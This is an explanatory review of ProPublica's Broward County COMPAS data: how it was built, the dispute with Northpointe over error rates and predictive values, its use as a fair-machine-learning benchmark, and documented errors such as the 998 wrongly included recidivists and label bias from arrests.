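# ProPublica's COMPAS data as a test set for fair machine learning, and its critics

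## What ProPublica collected and what researchers predict with it

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the risk scores and arrest records of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters were investigating whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending, was biased against Black people. Researchers in fair machine learning, who try to keep a model's errors from falling more heavily on one group than another, then adopted the records as a benchmark, a fixed dataset and task on which they compare methods. Critics of this use doubt that a better fairness score on the Broward data is evidence of anything beyond that dataset.

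The best-known critics are Bao and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). As *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises their case, researchers treat the data as a purely technical exercise, and readers may then mistake the results for advice about criminal justice. Biases in the recorded outcomes, the racial categories, the other variables and the selection of people could invalidate such advice. *Beyond Incompatibility* also illustrates why researchers keep using the data. It accepts the objections but still runs its experiment on the data, because it improves a method first presented on them and aims for a direct comparison. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, concludes that the records did a great deal to draw attention to algorithmic fairness but have several limitations as an all-purpose benchmark.

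### COMPAS and its use in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment instrument, a structured tool for estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or face a new arrest. In *Machine Bias*, the article that presented ProPublica's findings, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) trace it to Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan. The two founded Northpointe, now equivant, in 1989. Their questionnaire has 137 items, answered partly by the defendant and partly from criminal records. It asks, for example, whether a parent ever went to prison and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. It does not ask about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items are not used to calculate the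 risk score; they record a person's needs, which matter for treatment and supervision.

The Broward sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve crowded jails and identify defendants who could safely await trial at home. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a study for the sheriff, describes how staff interviewed people at the main jail for about twenty minutes and checked their records. Staff then obtained three scores from 1 to 10, for recidivism (reoffending), violence and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores went to the judge at the first hearing and also guided supervision after release. Electronic monitoring was recommended for people with the highest scores.

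It is unclear how much the scores changed decisions. Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much the judge, John Hurley, relied on them, and Hurley later told ProPublica that he had not used COMPAS "in a couple years". Broward did not use COMPAS scores in sentencing, although judges in Wisconsin cited them when sentencing defendants.

The earlier study suggests that COMPAS scores covered a narrower group than Angwin and colleagues describe. They write that nearly everyone arrested in the county received a score, but the earlier study reports 9,408 assessments in 2009, against 94,253 jail bookings in the eighteen months from January of that year. Interviewers did not cover the satellite booking sites, and they missed people who refused, people too impaired to answer and people with bonds so low that they were likely to leave quickly. ProPublica later obtained scores for 18,610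 people over two years, a similar number per year.

### How ProPublica built the data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters chose Broward because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. They obtained all the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff. They discarded assessments made at parole, probation or other stages, which left 11,757 people.

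To find out what happened to these people, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They linked the sources by first name, last name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. The follow-up ran to about 1 April 2016.

ProPublica used a new arrest within two years as the outcome, because Northpointe's guide describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony over that period. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a hearing and charges for crimes that predated the assessment. To decide which case had prompted each score, it looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the score.

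*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reconstructs how ProPublica selected the people in its data. ProPublica dropped the last 756 identification numbers, for reasons Barenstein could not establish, and removed people for whom it had found no case, which left 10,331. ProPublica then kept anyone with two years of follow-up outside jail and prison, plus anyone with a new arrest within two years. This rule introduced a construction error into the resulting two-year file of 7,214 people, which most papers use. ProPublica ran its own regressions on a smaller set of 6,172 people because it also needed details of the original case.

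Each row of the two-year file describes one defendant. The main columns give:

- age, sex, and race as the sheriff's office classified it;
- counts of juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, other juvenile offences and prior offences;
- the current charge and whether it is a felony or a misdemeanour;
- the COMPAS scores for general and violent recidivism;
- a yes-or-no flag for a new arrest within two years.

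Of the 7,214 people, 3,696 are Black and 2,454 are white. The remaining 1,064 are listed as Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "Other", and many analyses leave them out.

ProPublica's data lacks most of the inputs to a COMPAS score. Northpointe combines questionnaire answers into sub-scales, such as criminal involvement or substance abuse, and then combines the sub-scales with age to produce a score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to rebuild these sub-scales from ProPublica's records and additional probation data. They could recover all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. Those three sub-scales feed the general recidivism score, so 22 of its 26 underlying items are unavailable. If age correlates with the missing answers, for example, a model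 fitted to explain COMPAS scores from the available columns will attribute to age some of what those answers contribute.

### The prediction task

Machine-learning papers usually use three parts of the file. The inputs, X, are age, prior offences and the current charge. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic across which researchers measure fairness, usually race and sometimes sex. The label, Y, is the outcome to predict, coded 1 if the person was arrested again within two years and 0 if not. A researcher fits a model on some of the rows to predict Y from X, applies it to the rest, and compares its errors across the values of A. Some methods also give the model A as an input, while others use A only to measure or constrain the errors.

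AIF360, a software library of fairness methods, includes this prediction task. By default it keeps the demographic columns, the offence counts, the charge and the two-year recidivism flag, and it treats "no recidivism" as the favourable outcome. It leaves out the COMPAS score, so a model trained this way is a new predictor, connected to Northpointe's product only because it was trained on data about people COMPAS had scored.

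Papers on "COMPAS" may therefore either audit how the existing score treats different groups or train new models on the same data. ProPublica audited the score, and so does *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which applies causal methods to separate direct, indirect and spurious links between race and the score. The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses new models. It found that individual models had radically different error rates for each group, while averaging over many models shrank the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percent. That figure describes the thesis's own models and does not show whether Northpointe's score was fair to the people who received it.

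### ProPublica's numbers and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica treated every score of 5 or above as high risk, merging Northpointe's medium and high bands. Each defendant falls into one of four groups, based on whether they were rated high risk and whether they were recorded as reoffending. The fairness measures are ratios calculated from the number of defendants in each group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
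|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated high risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The base rate is the share of a group with a new arrest. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated high risk, which was 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk. The positive predictive value is the share of people rated high risk who had a new arrest.

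Angwin and colleagues concluded from the first two measures that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Overall accuracy was similar for the two groups, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to be labeled low-risk.

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. It argued mainly that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, as the positive predictive values indicate, and that this is what matters to an official who has a score but does not yet know the outcome. The company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates and of inflating the false positives by merging the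 medium and high bands.

ProPublica had the stronger argument about merging the medium and high score bands. According to its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk made the disparity larger, with Black defendants who had no new arrest three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk. ProPublica's evidence on base rates was weaker. It cited a regression in which Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for prior crimes, later recidivism, age and sex. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's conclusion about race fails because its model assumed a linear relationship with age, whereas COMPAS scores fall steeply with age among younger defendants and more gently among older ones. The published regression actually used three age bands, so the criticism does not fit it exactly,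 but bands that broad can also leave some of the effect of age unaccounted for.

ProPublica itself used the wrong denominator at one point in its public answer to Northpointe, when it described the 45 percent as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the tool had misclassified. That share is 37 percent (805 of 2,174), and for white defendants it is 41 percent. Among defendants scored as higher risk, the error is therefore slightly more common for white defendants, although among those who did not reoffend it is far more common for Black defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica quoted in the same piece, thought the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and at the same time biased from the defendant's.

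### Why both sides could be right about the numbers

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that arithmetic links the two sets of figures. Write p for a group's base rate, and FPR, FNR and PPV for the three measures. Then, for any group and any yes-or-no prediction with a PPV strictly between 0 and 1,

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The cells of the table show why. The first factor is the number of people with a new arrest divided by the number without one. The second is false positives divided by true positives (people rated high risk who did have a new arrest). The third is true positives divided by everyone with a new arrest. Their product is false positives divided by everyone without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate. The identity holds regardless of how the score works or why the base rates differ.

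With the rounded Broward figures:

- Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72 ≈ 0.44
- White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.41/0.59 × 0.52 ≈ 0.23

Apart from rounding, these are ProPublica's false positive rates. Calculated from the counts without rounding, the rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of a factor of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in false negative rates, and 0.85 from the slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants, which reduces the disparity.

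If COMPAS had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37 in both groups, roughly the values for all defendants together, and the base rates were unchanged, the false positive rates would still be about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. If it instead met ProPublica's standard, with an FPR of 0.32 and an FNR of 0.37 in both groups, a high-risk label would be right about 67 percent of the time for Black defendants and 56 percent for white defendants, which would not meet Northpointe's standard. An imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards when base rates differ. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently made the same observation at about the same time.

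Given similar predictive values, the identity makes some imbalance in error rates unavoidable. The size of the imbalance also depends on the false negative rates, which change with the cutoff and the score, so the identity doesn't justify the particular gap in Broward. It also doesn't settle which measure a court should care about. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and considers a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants a heavier penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The gap in false positive rates in Broward is about 21 percentage points, so if a high-risk label meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about six days more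 on average than white defendants with no new arrest. Where a high score leads to support services instead, the label may be a benefit, and the same gap in error rates would mean something different.

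## How the data became a standard test set

Chouldechova's paper of October 2016, which used ProPublica's figures to illustrate its mathematical identity, was among the first academic uses of the Broward data. In the same month, Zafar and colleagues used the records to train new models in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They called a gap in error rates between groups, the kind of gap ProPublica had measured, "disparate mistreatment", and proposed a way to train a classifier without it. Their method limits the covariance between the protected attribute and the distance of misclassified people from the model's decision boundary, so that errors are not concentrated in one group. They tested it on simulated data and then on the Broward data, where they compared it with rival methods.

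Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), looked for the release rule that best protects public safety, first with no fairness constraint and then under several common definitions of fairness. Without a constraint, the best rule applies one risk threshold to everyone, but under most of the definitions it needs a different threshold for each race. Using the Broward records, they estimated that the constraints could reduce public safety by a large amount.

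Later methods papers, which introduce a new algorithm or measure, mostly follow Zafar and colleagues in reporting how much a fairness method reduces the disparity and how much it lowers accuracy.

### From a workshop to a conference

Work on the data could spread through an existing workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), first held in 2014. Bender, Lum and Wilkerson report in *Understanding the context and consequences of pre-trial detention* that 5 of the 13 talks and papers at FAT/ML in 2016 were about the fairness of the ProPublica data. ProPublica had published only that May, so using its data was not yet an established practice. Bender and colleagues attribute this interest to the article, which started a public argument about fair prediction, and to the simultaneous release of the data, which let quantitative researchers join in.

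By July 2018 the workshop was hosting papers that drew conclusions about prediction in general from the COMPAS data. *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes a neural network trained to predict recidivism while a second network was trained to detect race from its output. The first network learned to produce output from which the second couldn't detect race. It predicted recidivism more accurately than COMPAS and came closer to meeting two of three fairness measures. The paper also claims that the model "can be generalized to any prediction and demographic", but an experiment on one county's defendants can't establish that.

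By then the workshop had led to a conference, FAT*, later renamed FAccT. Benthall (2018), in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, explains the asterisk as a wildcard, showing that the conference had a wider scope than the earlier workshops. The organisers promised 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees at New York University's law school in February 2018 (FAT*, 2018). No paper title in the programme published by FAccT mentions COMPAS, but one paper, by Barabas and colleagues, is about actuarial risk assessment, and at least two of the tutorials discussed COMPAS.

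One tutorial was Arvind Narayanan's survey of 21 definitions of fairness. *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), a set of notes on the tutorial, records that he used COMPAS to explain statistical bias, the difference between an estimator's expected value and the true value. He said the scores were unbiased in this sense, but only as predictions of rearrest, which is not the same as reoffending. Bender and colleagues gave the other tutorial, for researchers who work with the ProPublica data or similar records. They objected that "individuals and their stories become counts in a confusion matrix", the table of right and wrong predictions from which researchers calculate error rates. They argued that nobody can call a recommendation to detain someone fair without knowing what detention does to that person. Wilkerson, who had spent two years in pre-trial detention after two false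 accusations of armed robbery, described how detention had affected his case.

### Shared comparisons and shared software

At FAT* 2019, Friedler and colleagues presented *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning*, which compared ordinary classifiers and several fairness methods on the same datasets. These were Adult (census records, with income as the label), German Credit (loan applicants), Ricci (a promotion exam for firefighters) and two versions of the ProPublica data, one for any new arrest and one for violent offences. They prepared each dataset in more than one way, for example by encoding categories as numbers differently, and repeated the random split into training and test data. The fairness results changed with both the preparation and the split, and they concluded that fairness methods might be more brittle than people had thought. If two papers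 prepare the ProPublica data differently, a difference between their results may therefore come from the preparation rather than the methods.

Software packages gave researchers a common way to prepare the data. In March 2017, Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* used a hypothetical risk model built from ProPublica's data to demonstrate a Python library for auditing models. IBM's AIF360, released in 2018, went further and included the data as a ready-made object. Once the file is in place, a single line of code, `CompasDataset()`, returns a table ready for training. The package drops rows with missing values, turns categories into columns of zeros and ones, and marks which group counts as privileged. A researcher can therefore test a new method on the data without knowing anything about Broward County.

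Researchers do not all use the same defaults, and many papers do not say which they used. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 dataset-publication pairs from 142 articles. For 47 of the pairs, about one in six, they could not make even an educated guess at which protected attributes the researchers had used. They also found that such choices change fairness measures and the ranking of models, as Friedler and colleagues had warned five years earlier.

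### A typical experiment

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, provide a recent example. Their paper is mainly theoretical. It deals with scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that of all the people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30 percent have the outcome. For any such score and a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

**imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × (P(G=1 | Y=1) − P(G=1 | Y=0))**

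Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, which is close to ProPublica's complaint. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score, which is close to Northpointe's defence. Both are weighted sums that give the most weight to where the two groups overlap. Mean-squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. The term in brackets is the share of Black defendants among people with a new arrest minus their share among people without one.

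With the counts of Black and white defendants in the two-year file, the bracket is about 0.12 (0.66 − 0.55, with both figures rounded). Suppose a model had an MSE of 0.21 and no miscalibration. If the remaining imbalance were the same for people with and without a new arrest, Black defendants would score about 10 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same outcome. A more accurate model would have less imbalance overall.

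The experiment checks that the identity holds approximately in samples of realistic size, and then looks at what existing fairness methods do to each term. It runs as follows:

1. Load the data. Elzayn and Goldin take the AIF360 version.
2. Clean it. They rely on the package's standard steps, code race as 1 for African-American and 0 for Caucasian, and remove race from the inputs.
3. Split it. Elzayn and Goldin do not report a split, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, follow a common procedure: 80 percent of rows for training and 20 percent for testing, chosen at random, with results averaged over three repetitions.
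4. Train baseline models. Elzayn and Goldin use logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, give them more and more of the columns, and adjust the scores so that they are calibrated overall.
5. Apply the fairness methods. They test several from AIF360 and from Fairlearn, a similar library, along with a logistic regression of their own that penalises imbalance.
6. Plot accuracy against disparity. Their version has mean-squared error on one axis and total unfairness on the other.

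The points lie close to the line that the theory predicts. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to reduce accuracy, which raised the total. On the COMPAS data, penalising the imbalance in one outcome class increased it in the other until the gap changed direction. On some of the other datasets, both imbalances shrank. The proof does not depend on the Broward data, and the paper repeats the experiment on Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, but COMPAS is the example in the main text and the rest are in an appendix.

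Li and colleagues compare methods, which is the more usual kind of study, and their results suggest that the COMPAS data also suit a methods paper because they give a new method a large gap to reduce. Of the six combinations of dataset and protected attribute that they tested, the two from COMPAS had the largest gaps before treatment. Untreated models predicted "no recidivism" for the two racial groups at rates 28.7 percentage points apart, while the gap between the sexes in the credit-card data was only 2.1 points, which leaves little to improve. The untreated COMPAS models were 64.6 percent accurate. One method, which changes predicted labels after training, cut the racial gap to 2.4 points and accuracy to 60.5 percent. Another, which adjusts correlations in the training data, cut the gap to 8.0 points and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy.

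### How often researchers use it

The Broward data is the second most used dataset in algorithmic fairness by the best available count, though in 2019 Barenstein called it "perhaps the most widely used dataset" in the field. The count comes from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to June 2021. The survey selected articles whose titles contained words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity", and excluded by hand those that used the words in another sense. The remaining 558 articles included 81 uses of COMPAS, about one for every seven articles. The 558 also include work on images, text and ranking, so the share among papers that use tabular data to classify people must be higher.

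In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) counted datasets in 95 software engineering studies, which they found through a database search last updated in September 2025.

| Dataset | Fairness research, 2014 to June 2021 (558 articles) | Software fairness, to September 2025 (95 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 48 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 30 |
| German Credit | 35 | 37 |
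| Bank Marketing | 19 | 27 |
| Credit Card Default | 11 | 18 |

COMPAS appears in nearly a third of the software studies. This is not evidence that its use has grown, because the two samples come from different fields and both totals cover many years. Researchers still use it. In April 2026, Li and colleagues described Adult, Compas and Credit as "well-established benchmarks in prior fairness research" and used them to advise software engineers against replacing older fairness methods with large language models.

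Most other datasets are rarely used. Of the 226 in the 2014–2021 survey, over 100 appear only once, and just nine appear in ten or more articles.

### Why the habit lasted

Bao, Zhou and colleagues published *It's COMPASlicated* in 2021 in the datasets and benchmarks track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The group included computer scientists, a statistician, risk-assessment researchers and a member of the American Civil Liberties Union. Two of them, Kristian Lum and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had given tutorials at the first FAT*, and Venkatasubramanian had also co-written the 2019 comparison, so some of the criticism came from people who had helped to build the field.

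Critics describe a cycle in which an influential paper tests its method on a dataset and later papers repeat the experiment so that readers can compare the results. Reviewers come to expect the dataset, and an author who leaves it out risks rejection for failing to compare with established benchmarks. Conference schedules add to the pressure, because authors sometimes have less than a week to run a new experiment during a rebuttal period. This favours any free dataset that describes people and records their demographic group. COMPAS meets those requirements, and it also has the prestige of "real-world" data and a link to a famous article. Since methods build on one another within a year or two, a dataset can seem to be an agreed benchmark before anyone has studied it closely.

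Bao and colleagues base this account on their knowledge of the field. They cite no study of reviewers or authors, and they label the "overuse" of COMPAS as their opinion. They report only one observation from reviewing, and it concerns a different problem. One of them had several times seen manuscripts in which a high-risk prediction counted as the desirable result for a defendant, only because "high risk" was the positive label in the data.

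Other sources support parts of the account. The direct comparison in *Beyond Incompatibility* is an example of the copying that Bao and colleagues describe. The 2014–2021 survey found that the tenth most used dataset, with seven articles, was a simulated one from a 2017 paper by Zafar and colleagues. Researchers can't have chosen simulated data for its realism, so they probably chose it for precedent and convenience. The same survey lists many papers that use sex as a protected attribute in German Credit, although published documentation shows that researchers cannot reliably recover sex from that file.

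The claims about fear of rejection and hurried rebuttals remain plausible but undocumented. The loop also cannot explain the first wave of papers in 2016, which came before there was a benchmark to copy, though it may matter more for the years since. Simson (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, notes that datasets with known flaws are still widely used, and presents a corpus of 44 datasets with documented default processing. If researchers stay with COMPAS because it is convenient, a corpus like this should lead some of them to switch, but it would do little for authors who expect reviewers to ask for COMPAS.

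## Errors in the file, and the gap between rearrest and reoffending

The two-year file wrongly includes 998 people. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did the work independently of the agency, found them by plotting the number of defendants against COMPAS assessment date. ProPublica's records of new arrests stop at about 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 has two full years of follow-up, and the number of defendants should fall to zero at that date.

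The number of people in the file falls after the cutoff, but not to zero, because ProPublica required two years of follow-up only for people with no new arrest. People assessed after the cutoff therefore stayed in the file only if they had a new arrest. Of the people in the file who were assessed in each quarter up to March 2014, between 35 and 38 percent had a new arrest. In later quarters, 99 or 100 percent did.

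### What the correction changes

Barenstein's correction removes everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, which takes out the 998 and nobody else.

| | Everyone, as published | Everyone, corrected | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 | 3,139 | 2,132 |
| People with a new arrest | 3,251 | 2,253 | 1,344 | 644 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% | 42.8% | 30.2% |
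| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 48.6% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% | 27.9% | 48.8% |

The false positive rate stays at 1,282 of 3,963 because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The racial gap in false positives that ProPublica reported is therefore unchanged. The false negative rate barely changes because 62 percent of the 998 extra people had medium or high scores, against 63 percent of the other recidivists. The positive predictive value falls because removing the extra people removes 623 correct high-risk ratings and no incorrect ones.

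The correction weakens Northpointe's argument more than ProPublica's. Northpointe relied on predictive values, which differ between Black and white defendants by about 4 percentage points in the published file and 6 in the corrected one. In the corrected file, a high-risk label on a white defendant is wrong slightly more than half the time. Northpointe used ProPublica's file for its reply and did not notice the error.

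Correcting the file also shrinks COMPAS's advantage over a trivial rule, predicting "no new arrest" for everybody, from about ten percentage points to two. In the published file, the rule is right for 54.9 percent of people and COMPAS, at ProPublica's cutoff, is right for 65.4 percent. In the corrected file, the figures are 63.8 and 65.8 percent. COMPAS ranks people by risk equally well in both versions, so the change comes from the lower rearrest rate in the corrected file.

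The stable false positive rate is less reassuring for methods papers, because their models are trained on ProPublica's file, while COMPAS scores existed before it was built. The extra recidivists multiply the odds of a new arrest by 1.44 (3,251 divided by 2,253). If they otherwise resemble the other recidivists, a model trained on the published file will predict a 50 percent chance of a new arrest for a person whose actual chance is 41 percent. With the usual cutoff of 50 percent, the model will also flag people whose actual chance is between 41 and 50 percent, which raises its false positive rate and lowers its false negative rate.

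Bao and colleagues cite this finding but describe it inaccurately. In their appendix they attribute the inflated rate to a "longer timeframe" for people with a new arrest, and in their list of problems they call it a difference in follow-up periods. The follow-up for the 998 was shorter, between 15 months and two years. The longer period was the one from which ProPublica drew recidivists, which ran to December 2014. A researcher who took the appendix literally might try to remove arrests after the two-year mark, but the label already excludes them. The 220 people whose first new arrest came after that mark count as non-recidivists.

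Removing the 998 does not fix the file's smaller errors. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, so the file lists people as older than they were when COMPAS scored them, and age is one of the main inputs to any model. The file may also omit later arrests of people who moved away from Florida.

### Scores that do not fit

COMPAS first calculates a raw score, which has no natural unit, then converts it to a score from 1 to 10 (a decile) by ranking it against a reference group. A higher raw score should never produce a lower decile, but van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues found that it sometimes does in ProPublica's data (*A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, 2024). One man has a raw recidivism score of 0.14 and a decile of 7, while another has a raw score of 0.11 and a decile of 8.

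They found the problem while testing whether the supervision level that COMPAS recommends follows consistently from its risk scores. A recommendation counted as inconsistent if, for example, someone received a stricter level than a person with higher risk scores on every scale. 84 percent of the recommendations were consistent when they used raw scores, and 100 percent were when they used deciles. Deciles are a coarser version of the same scores, so using them should not have removed any contradictions.

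When applied to the conversion itself, the test found that all the violent recidivism scores were consistent, but only 23 percent of the general recidivism scores were. A single misplaced record can contradict many correct ones, so the other 77 percent of the deciles are not necessarily wrong. The cut-points in the company's guide reproduce the deciles for only 6 percent of the general scores, but the guide dates from 2019 and the scores from 2013 and 2014.

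van Woerkom and colleagues suggest several possible causes: a faulty conversion, scales that changed over the years, different reference groups for different kinds of defendant, or scores attached to the wrong people. They consider different reference groups unlikely, since the two people in the example are both men, aged 23 and 31. Whatever the cause, it affects audits of COMPAS, which normally use the deciles, but not models trained without the score.

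Rudin and colleagues looked for scores that seemed too low for the person's record and found one person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery and battery on police officers, who had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. According to Northpointe's documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, and Rudin and colleagues estimate that neither makes much difference among older people. They argue that such a low score should be impossible unless someone entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. They cannot confirm this, because the formula is secret.

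Data-entry mistakes are plausible with a questionnaire of 137 items. If 1 percent of entries were wrong at random, about three forms in four would contain at least one mistake. But ProPublica's matching of scores to criminal records may also be at fault. If the 3.75 percent error rate that ProPublica found in a sample of 400 holds throughout, about 270 rows of the two-year file contain a bad match. Scores that look too high are harder to interpret, because questionnaire answers missing from the data could explain them.

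### No agreed version

Researchers have not agreed on a corrected version of the file. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that the only standard way to prepare the data is ProPublica's own, which does not address these faults.

Some recent work uses the published file without correcting it. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) list 7,214 rows in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, a paper for a 2026 software engineering conference. They give the share of non-recidivists as 54.9 percent, which is the uncorrected figure, and write that their benchmark datasets need no additional cleaning.

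Their results contain an anomaly that someone familiar with the data might have caught. Four of their six types of model are 64 to 68 percent accurate on COMPAS and 80 to 82 percent accurate on a dataset of credit-card defaults. The other two types are 81 or 82 percent accurate on COMPAS and 66 or 67 percent accurate on credit cards. The most likely explanation is that the results for the two datasets were swapped in those columns.

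*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) uses 5,050 defendants. This total matches neither the published file nor the 6,172 people in ProPublica's regressions, and it is smaller than the 5,271 Black and white defendants in the corrected file. The total alone does not show whether the late-assessed recidivists are still included.

The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* found that measured unfairness varies from one training run to the next, even on identical rows. Part of the variation comes from the size of the test set. If a researcher holds back a fifth of the two-year file for testing, the test set contains about 360 Black and 300 white defendants with no new arrest. At ProPublica's false positive rates, the gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups has a margin of error of about 7 points. Comparing two methods on the same split is more precise, but a difference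 of a few points between papers that used different splits may be noise.

The problem is worse for smaller groups, such as women of one race. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes replacing single figures with statistical tests that also show the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeat each experiment with 20 random seeds and average the results. Results from one method, which re-encodes the data to hide group membership, varied so much that they left the confidence intervals off their charts. On COMPAS, this method sometimes removed one of the two outcomes, so the next model had only one to learn from. Their models learn from artificial records with noise added for privacy, so ordinary experiments may be more stable. Averaging reduces random variation but cannot remove an error present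 in every run, such as the 998 extra recidivists.

### Arrests and offences

Even without errors, the file would record arrests rather than offences. Some people reoffend and escape arrest, and police arrest others who have done nothing. Bao and colleagues argue that this error differs by race, because police patrol some areas more heavily than others and may also be biased in whom they arrest. Restricting the label to violent crime does not clearly solve the problem. Bao and colleagues cite Fogliato and colleagues, who found that the chance of an arrest for a violent offence also varies with characteristics of the offence, including race.

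An invented example shows how label bias can hide a disparity. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group reoffend. Police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in group A and 200 in group B, and nobody else. In both groups, a model flags 60 percent of the people with a new arrest and 30 percent of everyone else. The model cannot distinguish reoffenders who escaped arrest from people who did not reoffend.

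| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Reoffenders with a new arrest | 300 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 180 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Reoffenders with no new arrest | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 30 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| All reoffenders flagged by the model | 210 (52.5%) | 180 (45%) |

A researcher who has only the arrest data sees a true positive rate of 60 percent in both groups. The model is therefore fair by a common standard, equal opportunity, which requires these rates to be equal. But among people who actually reoffend, it flags 52.5 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B. Testing on more data of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because the new labels would contain the same error.

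Sensitivity analysis can show how much such errors would matter. The researcher assumes a range of possible label errors and recalculates the result for each. In the example, if police arrest a share *d* of a group's reoffenders, the model catches this share of them:

**0.6 × d + 0.3 × (1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.3 × d**

The true gap between the groups is therefore 0.3 times the difference in their arrest shares. It is below 5 percentage points if the shares differ by less than about 17 points. A researcher who doesn't know the exact difference can still rely on a conclusion that holds for every plausible value.

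But the analysis cannot show which values are plausible, because that requires an independent record of offending, which the Broward data lacks. The simple formula also assumes that the model flags reoffenders who were not rearrested at the same rate as people who did not reoffend, and the researcher cannot check this either.

Bao and colleagues describe methods that correct a model for label error, but these require the error rate in each group. Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate sampling bias from the FBI's incident records and concluded that the usefulness of those records "seems fairly limited". Researchers in other fields improve their measures of crime by also interviewing people about offences they have committed, but ProPublica did not collect such data. According to another study that Bao and colleagues cite, enforcing fairness on wrongly labeled data can make a model both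 less accurate and less fair when it is tested against the true labels.

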